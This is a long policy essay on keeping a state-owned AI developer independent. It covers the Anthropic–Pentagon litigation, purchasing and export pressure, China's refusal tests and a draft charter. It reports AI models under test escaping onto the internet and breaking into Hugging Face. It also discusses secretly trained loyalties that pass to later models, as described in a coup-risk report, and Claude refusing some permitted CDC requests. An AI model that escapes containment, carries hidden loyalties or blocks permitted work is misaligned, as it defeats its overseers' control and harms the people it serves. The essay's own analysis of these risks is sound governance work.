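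About 40 per cent of British adults are 55 or over, so the survey gave older people far too much weight. If 50 per cent of the older respondents and 30 per cent of the younger ones thought the BBC effective, the survey would show 43 per cent, but correcting for age would lower the figure to 38. If 36 per cent of the older and 56 per cent of the younger thought so, the survey would still show 43, but the correction would raise it to 48. Correcting for age would not show how people without an account, or without the patience for a questionnaire, would have answered.

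In a 2004 poll taken soon after the Hutton inquiry, 42 per cent of people believed the BBC was independent of the government. The figure 21 years later was similar, but the questions and samples differed too much to show that opinion had stayed the same. Hanretty checked the turnover scores against the 2004 poll and others in which 38 per cent thought Danish broadcasting independent, 35 per cent thought so of Canada's CBC and 4 per cent placed Rai "outside of politics". The polls rank the broadcasters in the same order as the scores do, although the Italian poll dates from the 1980s and the question differed in each country.

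How much television people watch is also evidence of what they think of it. *Governance of Public Broadcasters and Television Consumption* (2010) found that people watched less television, including news, in countries where the state owned more of the stations. The difference was larger where a ministry regulated those stations than where a more independent body did. Where the stations regulated themselves, more state ownership was associated with more viewing. This doesn't prove that viewers notice the rules, because countries with self-regulating broadcasters may simply make better television. Users of a public AI model would have even less evidence of interference than viewers do, because each of them sees only their own conversations and could hardly tell if a minister had changed the answers.

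## Government pressure on AI developers and AI safety institutes

Users are more likely to hear about government interference if the developer refuses and goes to court. This happened in the United States in 2026, when Anthropic, a private company, had a dispute with the Defense Department over its Claude models. The court records show what the government asked for and how it reacted to a refusal, in more detail than is available for most disputes between the BBC and British ministers.

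### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically because it could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

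In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude for its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

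Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one case and as essential in the other.

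Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to comply. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies cut off access that day. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress designed to be independent of the White House, turned down a request to use a Claude model.

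Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

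### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, as the company's brief explains (Anthropic (2026)). A federal district court in California heard its challenge to Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation made under an older procurement law. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

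In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post. She found that the department had "flouted procedural safeguards" that Congress required (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By then the government had backed away from Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers had told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the department.

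Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, mostly for Anthropic. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, but Anthropic could not reach a model once the department had installed it. In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he filed another declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only future updates. Lin also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

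The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military procurement "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it failed to work as the user wanted, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and the department would need new versions of the model.

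On this reading, a safeguard can be a security risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court noted Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice.

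Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had enforced its contract openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term. Hegseth's and Trump's posts contain evidence for both motives, since they include attacks on Anthropic's ideology and repeated objections to a company limiting what the military can do.

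On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

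Congress could settle the matter sooner. In July, a defence bill for the following year contained language that would stop the government from labelling a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### What other developers accepted

Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful purposes, but the company said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, kept humans responsible for the use of force, and held the department to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if they later changed. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

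Lin's order quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the business, so this is weak evidence about how the safeguards work. But the published parts of OpenAI's contract limited use in autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required a limit, while Anthropic's restriction applied even where law and policy allowed the use.

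Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities, though their companies stood to gain.

Competition made it easier for the government to punish a refusal. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". A state with one publicly owned developer might have no other supplier it trusted with secret work. The developer's managers would then have more bargaining power, but ministers would also have a stronger reason to override them.

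### The case for leaving military use to elected leaders

The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Soldiers also need to know that a tool will work when they use it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential software "reserves control over lawful military uses". A company that can forbid two uses could later forbid a third, perhaps during a war.

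Amodei accepted much of this. When he refused the terms, he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government was entitled to take that offer. It has a much weaker case for the measures that went further, such as ordering contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company.

The two restrictions also raise different questions for a public developer. Whether a model can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is a technical matter, and the developer's staff should at least be able to test it and publish what they can. How much surveillance a democracy should allow is a choice about values, which Tucker's conditions for independent bodies leave to elected politicians. But politicians can also use surveillance against their opponents to stay in power, so a parliament could decide the matter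 by public law and leave ministers no power to relax the rule by contract.

### Purchasing rules and "woke AI"

Governments can also use purchasing to influence a model's answers. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks the principles, the supplier must pay for the model's removal.

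In December 2025, the White House budget office explained how agencies should apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They were to ask suppliers for documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way for users to report bad answers. They were also to change existing contracts where practicable. These requirements were milder than the order's title suggested, since a supplier could comply largely by disclosing how it had built and tested its model, without handing over the weights.

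It is hard to tell how far the order has changed what models say. OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias in their models within four months of the order. They may have wanted to keep federal customers, but both had worked on bias before the order and also sell to people of every political view. The order's principles are vague enough for an official to call an unwelcome answer biased, and a developer might avoid such answers without being asked. When Trump banned Anthropic in February 2026, he called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", although the contract dispute concerned weapons and surveillance.

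### Export licences and model releases

A government can use licensing to control a company even when it isn't a customer. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In July officials said they would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chip sales in China. Critics pointed out that the constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia could have gone to court, but it also needed the government's goodwill for its next chip.

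Export controls have also nearly covered AI models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule applied generally, using a published computing threshold, but a government that grants licences case by case can delay a particular company's plans.

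The White House has also tried to influence a deployment decision directly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to a new model, Mythos, for defensive computer security work. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 more organisations, partly because they worried that the company lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use. The security argument may have been sound, but the public learned of it from a newspaper. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos by then, less than two months after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

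A public developer outside the United States would need American chips, so it could face this kind of pressure from the US government as well as its own.

### China's content rules

China's government controls the output of AI models mainly by licensing companies, most of which it does not own. Under rules in force since August 2023, AI services for the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that could subvert state power or harm national unity. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and official registration before launch.

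A technical standard from 2024 turns these rules into tests. The developer keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The second test stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything political. Developers must also check samples of their training data for forbidden material.

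In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to give shorter and less accurate answers. Part of the gap may come from training on a censored Chinese internet, but the gap remained when the researchers asked in English, which suggests that the developers' choices matter too. The tested models are now old, and newer ones may refuse at different rates.

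The American government's testing centre reported a similar pattern in September 2025, finding that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. In its AI plan of July 2025, the Trump administration had asked the centre to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Because that request was political, Pan and Xu's work is useful as independent support.

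China's rules are a clear example of political control over a model's answers that doesn't require the government to hold shares or board seats. Developers know what the tests cover and train their models to pass them. Some of this censorship is in the weights, so it can remain when people abroad download and run a model themselves. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity had to retrain a copy of DeepSeek's R1 to make it answer questions about some 300 censored topics.

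### The American and British safety institutes

The closest existing counterparts to a public developer's safety staff work in government institutes that test companies' AI models. The British institute is part of the technology department, and the American one belongs to an agency of the Commerce Department. Neither government passed a law to protect its institute when creating it, so either could change its institute's work by announcement.

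Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. Kyle presented the change as the next step in the institute's work, although it had already put much of its effort into security. Critics suspected that the government wanted to please the new Trump administration, and the timing is consistent with this but does not prove it.

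Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI safety institute, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In March Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners had dropped references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for dangerous abilities, under voluntary agreements with companies. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

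These changes in name, remit and instructions are well documented, but it is less clear whether politics has changed the findings. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before or around their release. The first major evaluation the American centre published under its new name was of DeepSeek, a foreign rival. This changed what the public gets to read, but it does not show that the centre stopped testing American models or softened its results. The British institute kept publishing critical work, including a broad report in December 2025 on the abilities and weaknesses of leading models.

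The best evidence of a withheld finding dates from before the two institutes were renamed. In October 2024 the American standards agency that housed the institute helped run an exercise in which outside researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. Wired reported in August 2025 that the agency had finished its report on the exercise but never published it, and that people familiar with the matter blamed fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If those people are right, officials withheld a safety finding before the new government had asked them for anything.

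The American institute was also easy to neglect because it was small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, while the British institute had about £66 million a year. Neither could make a company hand over a model or delay a release. If a public developer relied on such an institute to check its work, the officials doing the checking would answer to the same government.

### Refusing an owner

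The governments in these cases mostly did not own the companies they pressed. An owner would start with more power:

| Lever | Recorded case | What a private company could do | Position of a state-owned developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | The ban on Claude | Refuse, find other customers and sue | The owner could replace managers who refused |
| Purchasing rules on content | The "woke AI" order | Give up federal contracts | The owner could change its instructions or its charter |
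| Export licensing | Nvidia's H20 chip | Sue or leave the market | It could rarely sue its own government, and would still need foreign chips |
| Content licensing | China's registration rules | Leave the market | It could not leave |
| Staffing and budget | The two safety institutes | Find private investors | Ministers could cut its grant or change its leaders |

Anthropic won in California mainly on its rights to free speech and a fair hearing, which a state-owned American developer would probably lack. If a statute limited a minister's powers and gave the developer standing to sue, the developer might still argue, as Anthropic also did, that the minister had exceeded those powers.

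Private status did not guarantee Anthropic's independence either. Lin's order records Anthropic's estimate that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, a loss that a company with less money might not have risked. But the government could not dismiss Amodei or elect a new board to accept its terms. If the head of a state-owned developer had given the same answer on 26 February, the government could have dismissed them before the next day's deadline, and a successor could have signed the contract.

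## A charter for a public AI developer, tested against the recorded forms of pressure

A charter for a state-owned AI developer could bar ministers from replacing its head overnight, and broadcasters' charters already contain most of the rules it would need. But a frontier developer differs from a broadcaster in several ways, most of which give ministers more to gain from interfering or weaken the people who could refuse them.

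### Limits of the comparison

A frontier developer would need several times the BBC's income and have to compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies. Glenn Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, argues from experience in AI infrastructure that government will keep losing skilled people to industry until it offers competitive pay, a compelling mission and a culture that supports strong performers. Low pay would also make the developer easier for ministers to bully, because its safety staff could leave for better jobs instead of resisting.

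The armed forces would want its models. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, Claude was still the main AI tool at US Central Command during the strikes on Iran in March 2026. President Trump had already told agencies to stop using it, but the military had built it too deeply into classified systems to remove it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs an AI company and has reason to stress the technology's power, compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A government that even partly believed this would accept heavy political losses to control a developer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* asks when a government would decide that a frontier lab is too important to stay private. A government might use the same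 reasoning to end a public developer's independence.

Military work brings secrecy. Anyone can listen to what a broadcaster puts out, but the public would never see a model built for an intelligence agency. Rules that rely on publicity therefore cover less of an AI developer's work than of a broadcaster's.

A broadcaster can correct a false report or withdraw a programme. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch the model off, though it can't undo attacks that users have already carried out with it. Once the developer publishes the weights, the model exists "permanently, beyond anyone's power to withdraw", as Just Security puts it.

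The state would probably also be the developer's largest customer, so ministers could easily threaten to buy AI from a private company instead. British ministers cannot put similar pressure on the BBC by threatening to buy programmes from ITV.

### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

BBC journalists helped get *Real Lives* on air in 1985 by refusing to work. According to Amodei, AI models already write most of the code at the major AI companies. A minister who wanted a model retrained might soon need very few people to do it.

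*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to the seizure of power. Anyone who wanted to take or keep power illegally has always needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn others. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove this check.

The Forethought report describes three ways this could happen. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that obeyed only that leader, for example in the armed forces. Someone at a developer could secretly train a loyalty into a model, and that model might pass the loyalty on to later models it helped build. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack or persuade better than its opponents.

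Suppose a secret project needs 200 engineers, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing and telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. If AI cuts the team to ten, that chance rises to 82 per cent. Real engineers influence each other and a leader would choose them for loyalty, so the true figures would differ, but a smaller team would still be safer for the leader.

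The argument is a forecast, and it depends on AI becoming able to replace soldiers and officials far more fully than it can now. A company's executives could try the same thing, but a government that directly controlled a public developer would already have the models, the computers and legal authority over the staff.

AI models might also provide a new check. The Forethought report recommends training them to refuse to help with coups. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should respond to court orders and legislatures, and that judges or a legal review panel might control an off-switch. The threat of dismissal can't deter a model from refusing, but whoever controls its training can remove the refusal, so the protection depends on who has to approve changes to the model.

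### A draft charter

The following charter is this reference's own construction. It assumes a parliamentary country like Britain.

1. The developer exists to build safe and useful AI for the public, and may not train a model to serve a person, a party or the government of the day.
2. An independent commission sets the developer's income for five years at a time, and parliament can cut it only from the year after the next general election.
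3. The government, the opposition parties and an appointments commission each choose three of the main board's nine members, who serve single nine-year terms, one of which ends each year.
4. Only a court can dismiss a board member or the head of safety, and only for proven misconduct or incapacity.
5. A separate safety board, with the same rules on membership and its own staff, budget and computers, must approve every release and every high-risk use inside the developer by five votes of nine.
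6. Ministers can give the developer orders only in writing, and it publishes them at once, except that a secret order goes to a judge and a cross-party committee the same day and becomes public within a year.
7. A minister can delay a release once, for government users as well as the public, for up to 90 days and on stated safety or security grounds, but cannot order a release or the removal of a safeguard.
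8. Amending or replacing the charter takes two-thirds of parliament, including at least a third of the opposition's members.

The rule on written orders follows the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985). If the finance minister and the central bank disagree about monetary policy, the minister can give the bank's governor a written directive "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period". The minister must first consult the governor and get the cabinet's approval. The bank has to obey, but the government must publish the directive at once and lay it before Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament returns if it is not sitting.

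No Canadian government is known to have issued such a directive since Parliament created the power in 1967. Ministers may fear the publicity, or governors may give way before a directive is needed.

OpenAI has the nearest working model for the safety board. When the company restructured in October 2025, its safety and security committee stayed with the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. On safety matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not investors' returns.

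The committee has used this power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, later testified that it had formally requested two delays and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Kolter said there had been no pushback. A safety body can therefore delay a release inside a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead, although the public does not know how much the two delays cost.

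The committee also has weaknesses to learn from. Its members are part-time and have no known staff of their own for overseeing the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack on Hugging Face.

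OpenAI had not released those models, so a board that only approved releases would have had nothing to vote on. The draft therefore also covers high-risk uses inside the developer. "High-risk" would need a published definition, because Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" ones.

### A power to delay and none to compel

Ministers may have secret intelligence about a threat from a new model, so the draft lets them delay a release. It does not let them force one, because the developer can still release a delayed model later but may never be able to withdraw a released one. Broadcasting law can give ministers more power. The *Australian Broadcasting Corporation Act 1983*, for example, lets a minister direct the ABC to broadcast something in the national interest, but an unwanted broadcast does far less damage than an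 unwanted release might.

Amodei also proposes a government power to block releases, limited to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The power would come with protection against political favouritism. The proposal is for private companies, but the same list would narrow the grounds on which a minister could delay a public developer's releases.

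Delaying a model can also cause deaths. If a medical model would prevent 20 deaths a month, a 90-day delay would lead to about 60 deaths, and nobody could identify the people who died because of it. Delays also lower a model's value. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that frontier models depreciate within months. Several delays in a row could make a model worthless, so the draft allows only one.

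Ministers could abuse even a single delay. A government that expected a new model to give frank answers about its record could issue an order on 1 March and keep the model from voters until 30 May, after the election. A minister could also delay a release to help a private competitor that had given money to the minister's party.

The worst abuse would be to delay the public release while the security services used the model. That would give a small group exclusive access to the most capable AI, which is one of the three routes to a coup in the Forethought report. The draft therefore applies any delay to government users as well. The safety board could make an exception for hospitals or other likely targets that needed the model for defence.

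Courts could limit the other abuses only if they acted within days. Parliament could also require the opposition leader's consent to any delay in the three months before an election. The opposition leader might then block a justified delay, but would have to take the blame if an attack followed.

### Eight attacks on the charter

Suppose the charter is in force and the government has 55 per cent of the seats. The model is ready in February, and ministers want it released in April, before the May election.

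| Attack | Shortest time to succeed | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting funds | After the next election | An open vote that does nothing for the April release |
| Filling seats | Two years, with the appointments commission's help | Little in any one year |
| Dismissal | Months, if a court agrees | A public hearing it might lose |
| Abolition and re-founding | Days, where an ordinary law is enough | An open vote just before an election |
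| Private calls | An afternoon | Almost nothing, unless somebody talks |
| A claimed emergency | A day, under a general emergency law | A claim it must soon defend in parliament |
| Threats to contracts | Days | Disruption in departments that use the models |
| Control of chips or clearances | A day | Little, because it can keep its reasons secret |

Ministers could not use a budget cut to get the April release, because the cut would take effect only after the next election. They could do more harm by blocking an increase. If the cost of staying at the frontier rises by half each year, a developer that needs £10 billion now will need £22.5 billion in two years, and a fixed income will cover only 44 per cent of that. The funding commission would have to revise its figure often, and ministers would try to influence its members. A government might also withhold money that parliament had voted,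 as happened at Voice of America. Paying each year's income into a separate trust in advance would make this harder.

Gaining influence through appointments would take longer. A party entering government after nine years as the only opposition would already have chosen three of the nine members of each board. Its earlier choices would leave as its new ones joined, so it would never have more than four at once. If it also controlled the appointments commission, it could reach five within two years, so the government would have most to gain from capturing the commission. Leaving its own seats empty would not help it get an early release, because the safety board would still need five votes.

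To dismiss the head of safety, the minister would have to prove misconduct in court, and the hearing would probably run past April. The minister could instead offer the head of safety a better job or make the current one miserable. But the minister could not choose the replacement, and the safety board would still have to approve the release. In the United States, the president might be able to dismiss the board's members at will under the Supreme Court's ruling in Slaughter.

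A government could get round most of the rules by abolishing the developer and founding another. The Slovak government replaced RTVS with 78 votes out of 150, which is 22 short of the two-thirds the draft would require. In Hungary in 2010, Fidesz and its ally had two-thirds of the seats, but under the draft's requirement for opposition support they would also have needed 41 of the 123 other members. Jobbik, a far-right party outside the government, had 47, so a deal with that party alone would have been enough.

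In Britain the supermajority rule might not bind anyone. A 2011 Act required the support of two-thirds of all MPs for an early election. In October 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed to get that support, so it passed a new Act by ordinary majority in three days.

A private call from the minister to the developer's chair would have no legal force. The chair also could not approve the release alone, because five members of the safety board would have to agree, and the government would normally have chosen at most three or four of them. The minister could still get a smaller first release or a shorter test, which the board might sincerely call a compromise, and the government would lose almost nothing by this. If AI agents did much of the developer's work, an engineer with the right access might also change how a model was trained without the board knowing.

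The minister could claim that foreign hackers were about to attack hospitals. If this were true, the safety board could give the hospitals' security teams early access within a day or two. If the board refused, ministers might use a general emergency law. A 2004 Act lets British ministers make regulations that override most other laws in an emergency. These regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament, unless both Houses approve them. Seven days is long enough to publish a model's weights, so parliament would have to exempt the charter from such laws. The drawback is that nobody could quickly overrule a safety board that was wrong about a real emergency.

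Contracts are harder to protect. If government departments supplied £4 billion of the developer's £10 billion income, a threat to buy elsewhere would frighten its managers. The charter does not stop departments from buying elsewhere, because they should be free to reject a bad product. The main restraint is that switching is difficult, as the American military found with Claude. A public developer whose models were equally hard to replace could resist pressure for longer, but ministers would also want more control over it.

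The charter is weakest against a government's control of security clearances. A minister could withdraw the head of safety's clearance, leaving them in post but unable to read the most important test results. In December 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission suspended the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission revoked his clearance the following June, one day before it was due to expire, and the US government did not annul that decision until 2022. American courts rarely review the merits of such decisions. For the public developer, parliament could create a panel of security-cleared judges to review clearance decisions within days.

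Chips present a similar problem. A minister who allocates time on public supercomputers can slow a developer by favouring another project. The US government could also refuse to export the chips, and a foreign developer's charter would not bind it.

### Secrecy, repeal and possible remedies

The charter's exception for secret orders could defeat the rule that orders must be public. A British law of 1984 let ministers give directions to telecoms companies but required the ministers to lay each direction before Parliament, unless this would harm national security. Ministers used that exception for directions that made companies hand over communications records in bulk. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had been collecting the records since 1998, but the government did not admit this until November 2015. In 2016 a tribunal ruled that the collection had breached the right to privacy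 until that admission.

Under the draft, a judge and a cross-party committee would have seen those directions on the day ministers gave them. That would have been better than 17 years of silence, but the judge and committee could not have told voters. A government could also ask to keep an order secret after the year was up, and its opponents would struggle to argue about an order they had not read.

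The safety board has its own reasons for secrecy. When Fortune (2025) asked Kolter in November whether OpenAI's committee had ever had to halt a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. The public learned of the two delays only because Kolter later had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. A public developer could publish the number and length of its delays without describing the dangers that caused them.

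Outside auditors with access to a model and its training records could look for some of what secrecy hides, including slanted answers, missing safeguards and hidden loyalties, though they might miss a well-hidden loyalty. They would need clearances and computers, and they would be less independent if the government controlled both. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a cheaper body of about 14 resident scholars, costing around $12 million a year. It would study whether safety frameworks constrain developers and analyse incidents after they happen. It could notice that tests were getting shorter, but it could not find a hidden loyalty because it would have no access to proprietary models.

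Putting the charter in the constitution would make it harder to repeal. In December 2024 Germany's main parties wrote the Constitutional Court's basic structure and its judges' 12-year terms into the Basic Law, partly because they feared what a future government might do. This fits the insurance theory of independence well. But the rule that judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected remains in ordinary law, so a later majority could still change it.

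Constitutional rules also become outdated quickly when the technology changes every few months. It would be safer to entrench only the appointment rules, the ban on forced releases and the ban on models that serve a person or party. Even these would work only if the government was willing to obey the courts. Britain cannot entrench them without first changing its constitution.

Several states could own the developer together, as CERN's members run their laboratory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a corporation for building artificial general intelligence in which many investors and governments would hold shares, with a possible cap of 20 per cent for any one country. At that cap, it would take at least three governments voting together to outvote the other owners.

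But the computers would still be in some country's territory, and its government could cut off the electricity or send in soldiers, whatever the shareholders had agreed. More owners would also give more people access to secrets. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium company, and used them in Pakistan's nuclear programme.

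### The case for direct control by elected leaders

Many people think a developer this powerful should not be independent of elected leaders at all. They have mostly argued this about Anthropic, a private company, but much of their argument would also apply to the unelected board of a public developer.

Tsiphorah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that deciding what counts as a weapon, or when a human is sufficiently involved, requires legal, political and strategic judgement. Democracies traditionally leave such judgements to legislatures, courts and military authorities. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* accepts that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and safeguards, rather than companies acting alone. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* adds that the choice of bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's courage.

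In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson argues more bluntly that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, whoever controls it will have a power base that could rival the US military. He says no government will tolerate that, so the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader. This is partly a prediction, and it agrees with the theory of the cost of override. If ministers believe national survival is at stake, no realistic political penalty will stop them. A charter is therefore more likely to protect the April release decision than to keep a weapon away from the army.

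The democratic argument is less decisive than it sounds, because legislators are elected too. John Gruber (2026) notes that Congress was absent from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. When a parliament passes a charter, it decides in public what ministers may do, so a minister who obeys the charter is obeying an elected body. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* objects that a company's limits are only its leaders' preferences and weaken the political pressure for real laws. A charter would be a real law, but it would still leave the hardest decisions to people voters cannot remove, and a two-thirds rule would let one parliament bind the next.

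Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, replies that one can judge a decision by its likely outcome as well as by the process that produced it. That is reasonable, but a minister could use the same argument to justify ignoring a safety board.

Schneier and Sanders propose that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets, the US government should take them over and run their research like national laboratories, with oversight by Congress and civil-service pay. They expect democratic control to make the models more open and more responsive to the public. They do not discuss what would happen if a president wanted a model released before an election.

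A charter based on direct control would differ from the draft at most points:

| Matter | Draft charter | Charter for direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A commission sets it for five years | Parliament votes it each year |
| Head of the developer | The main board appoints | The minister appoints and dismisses |
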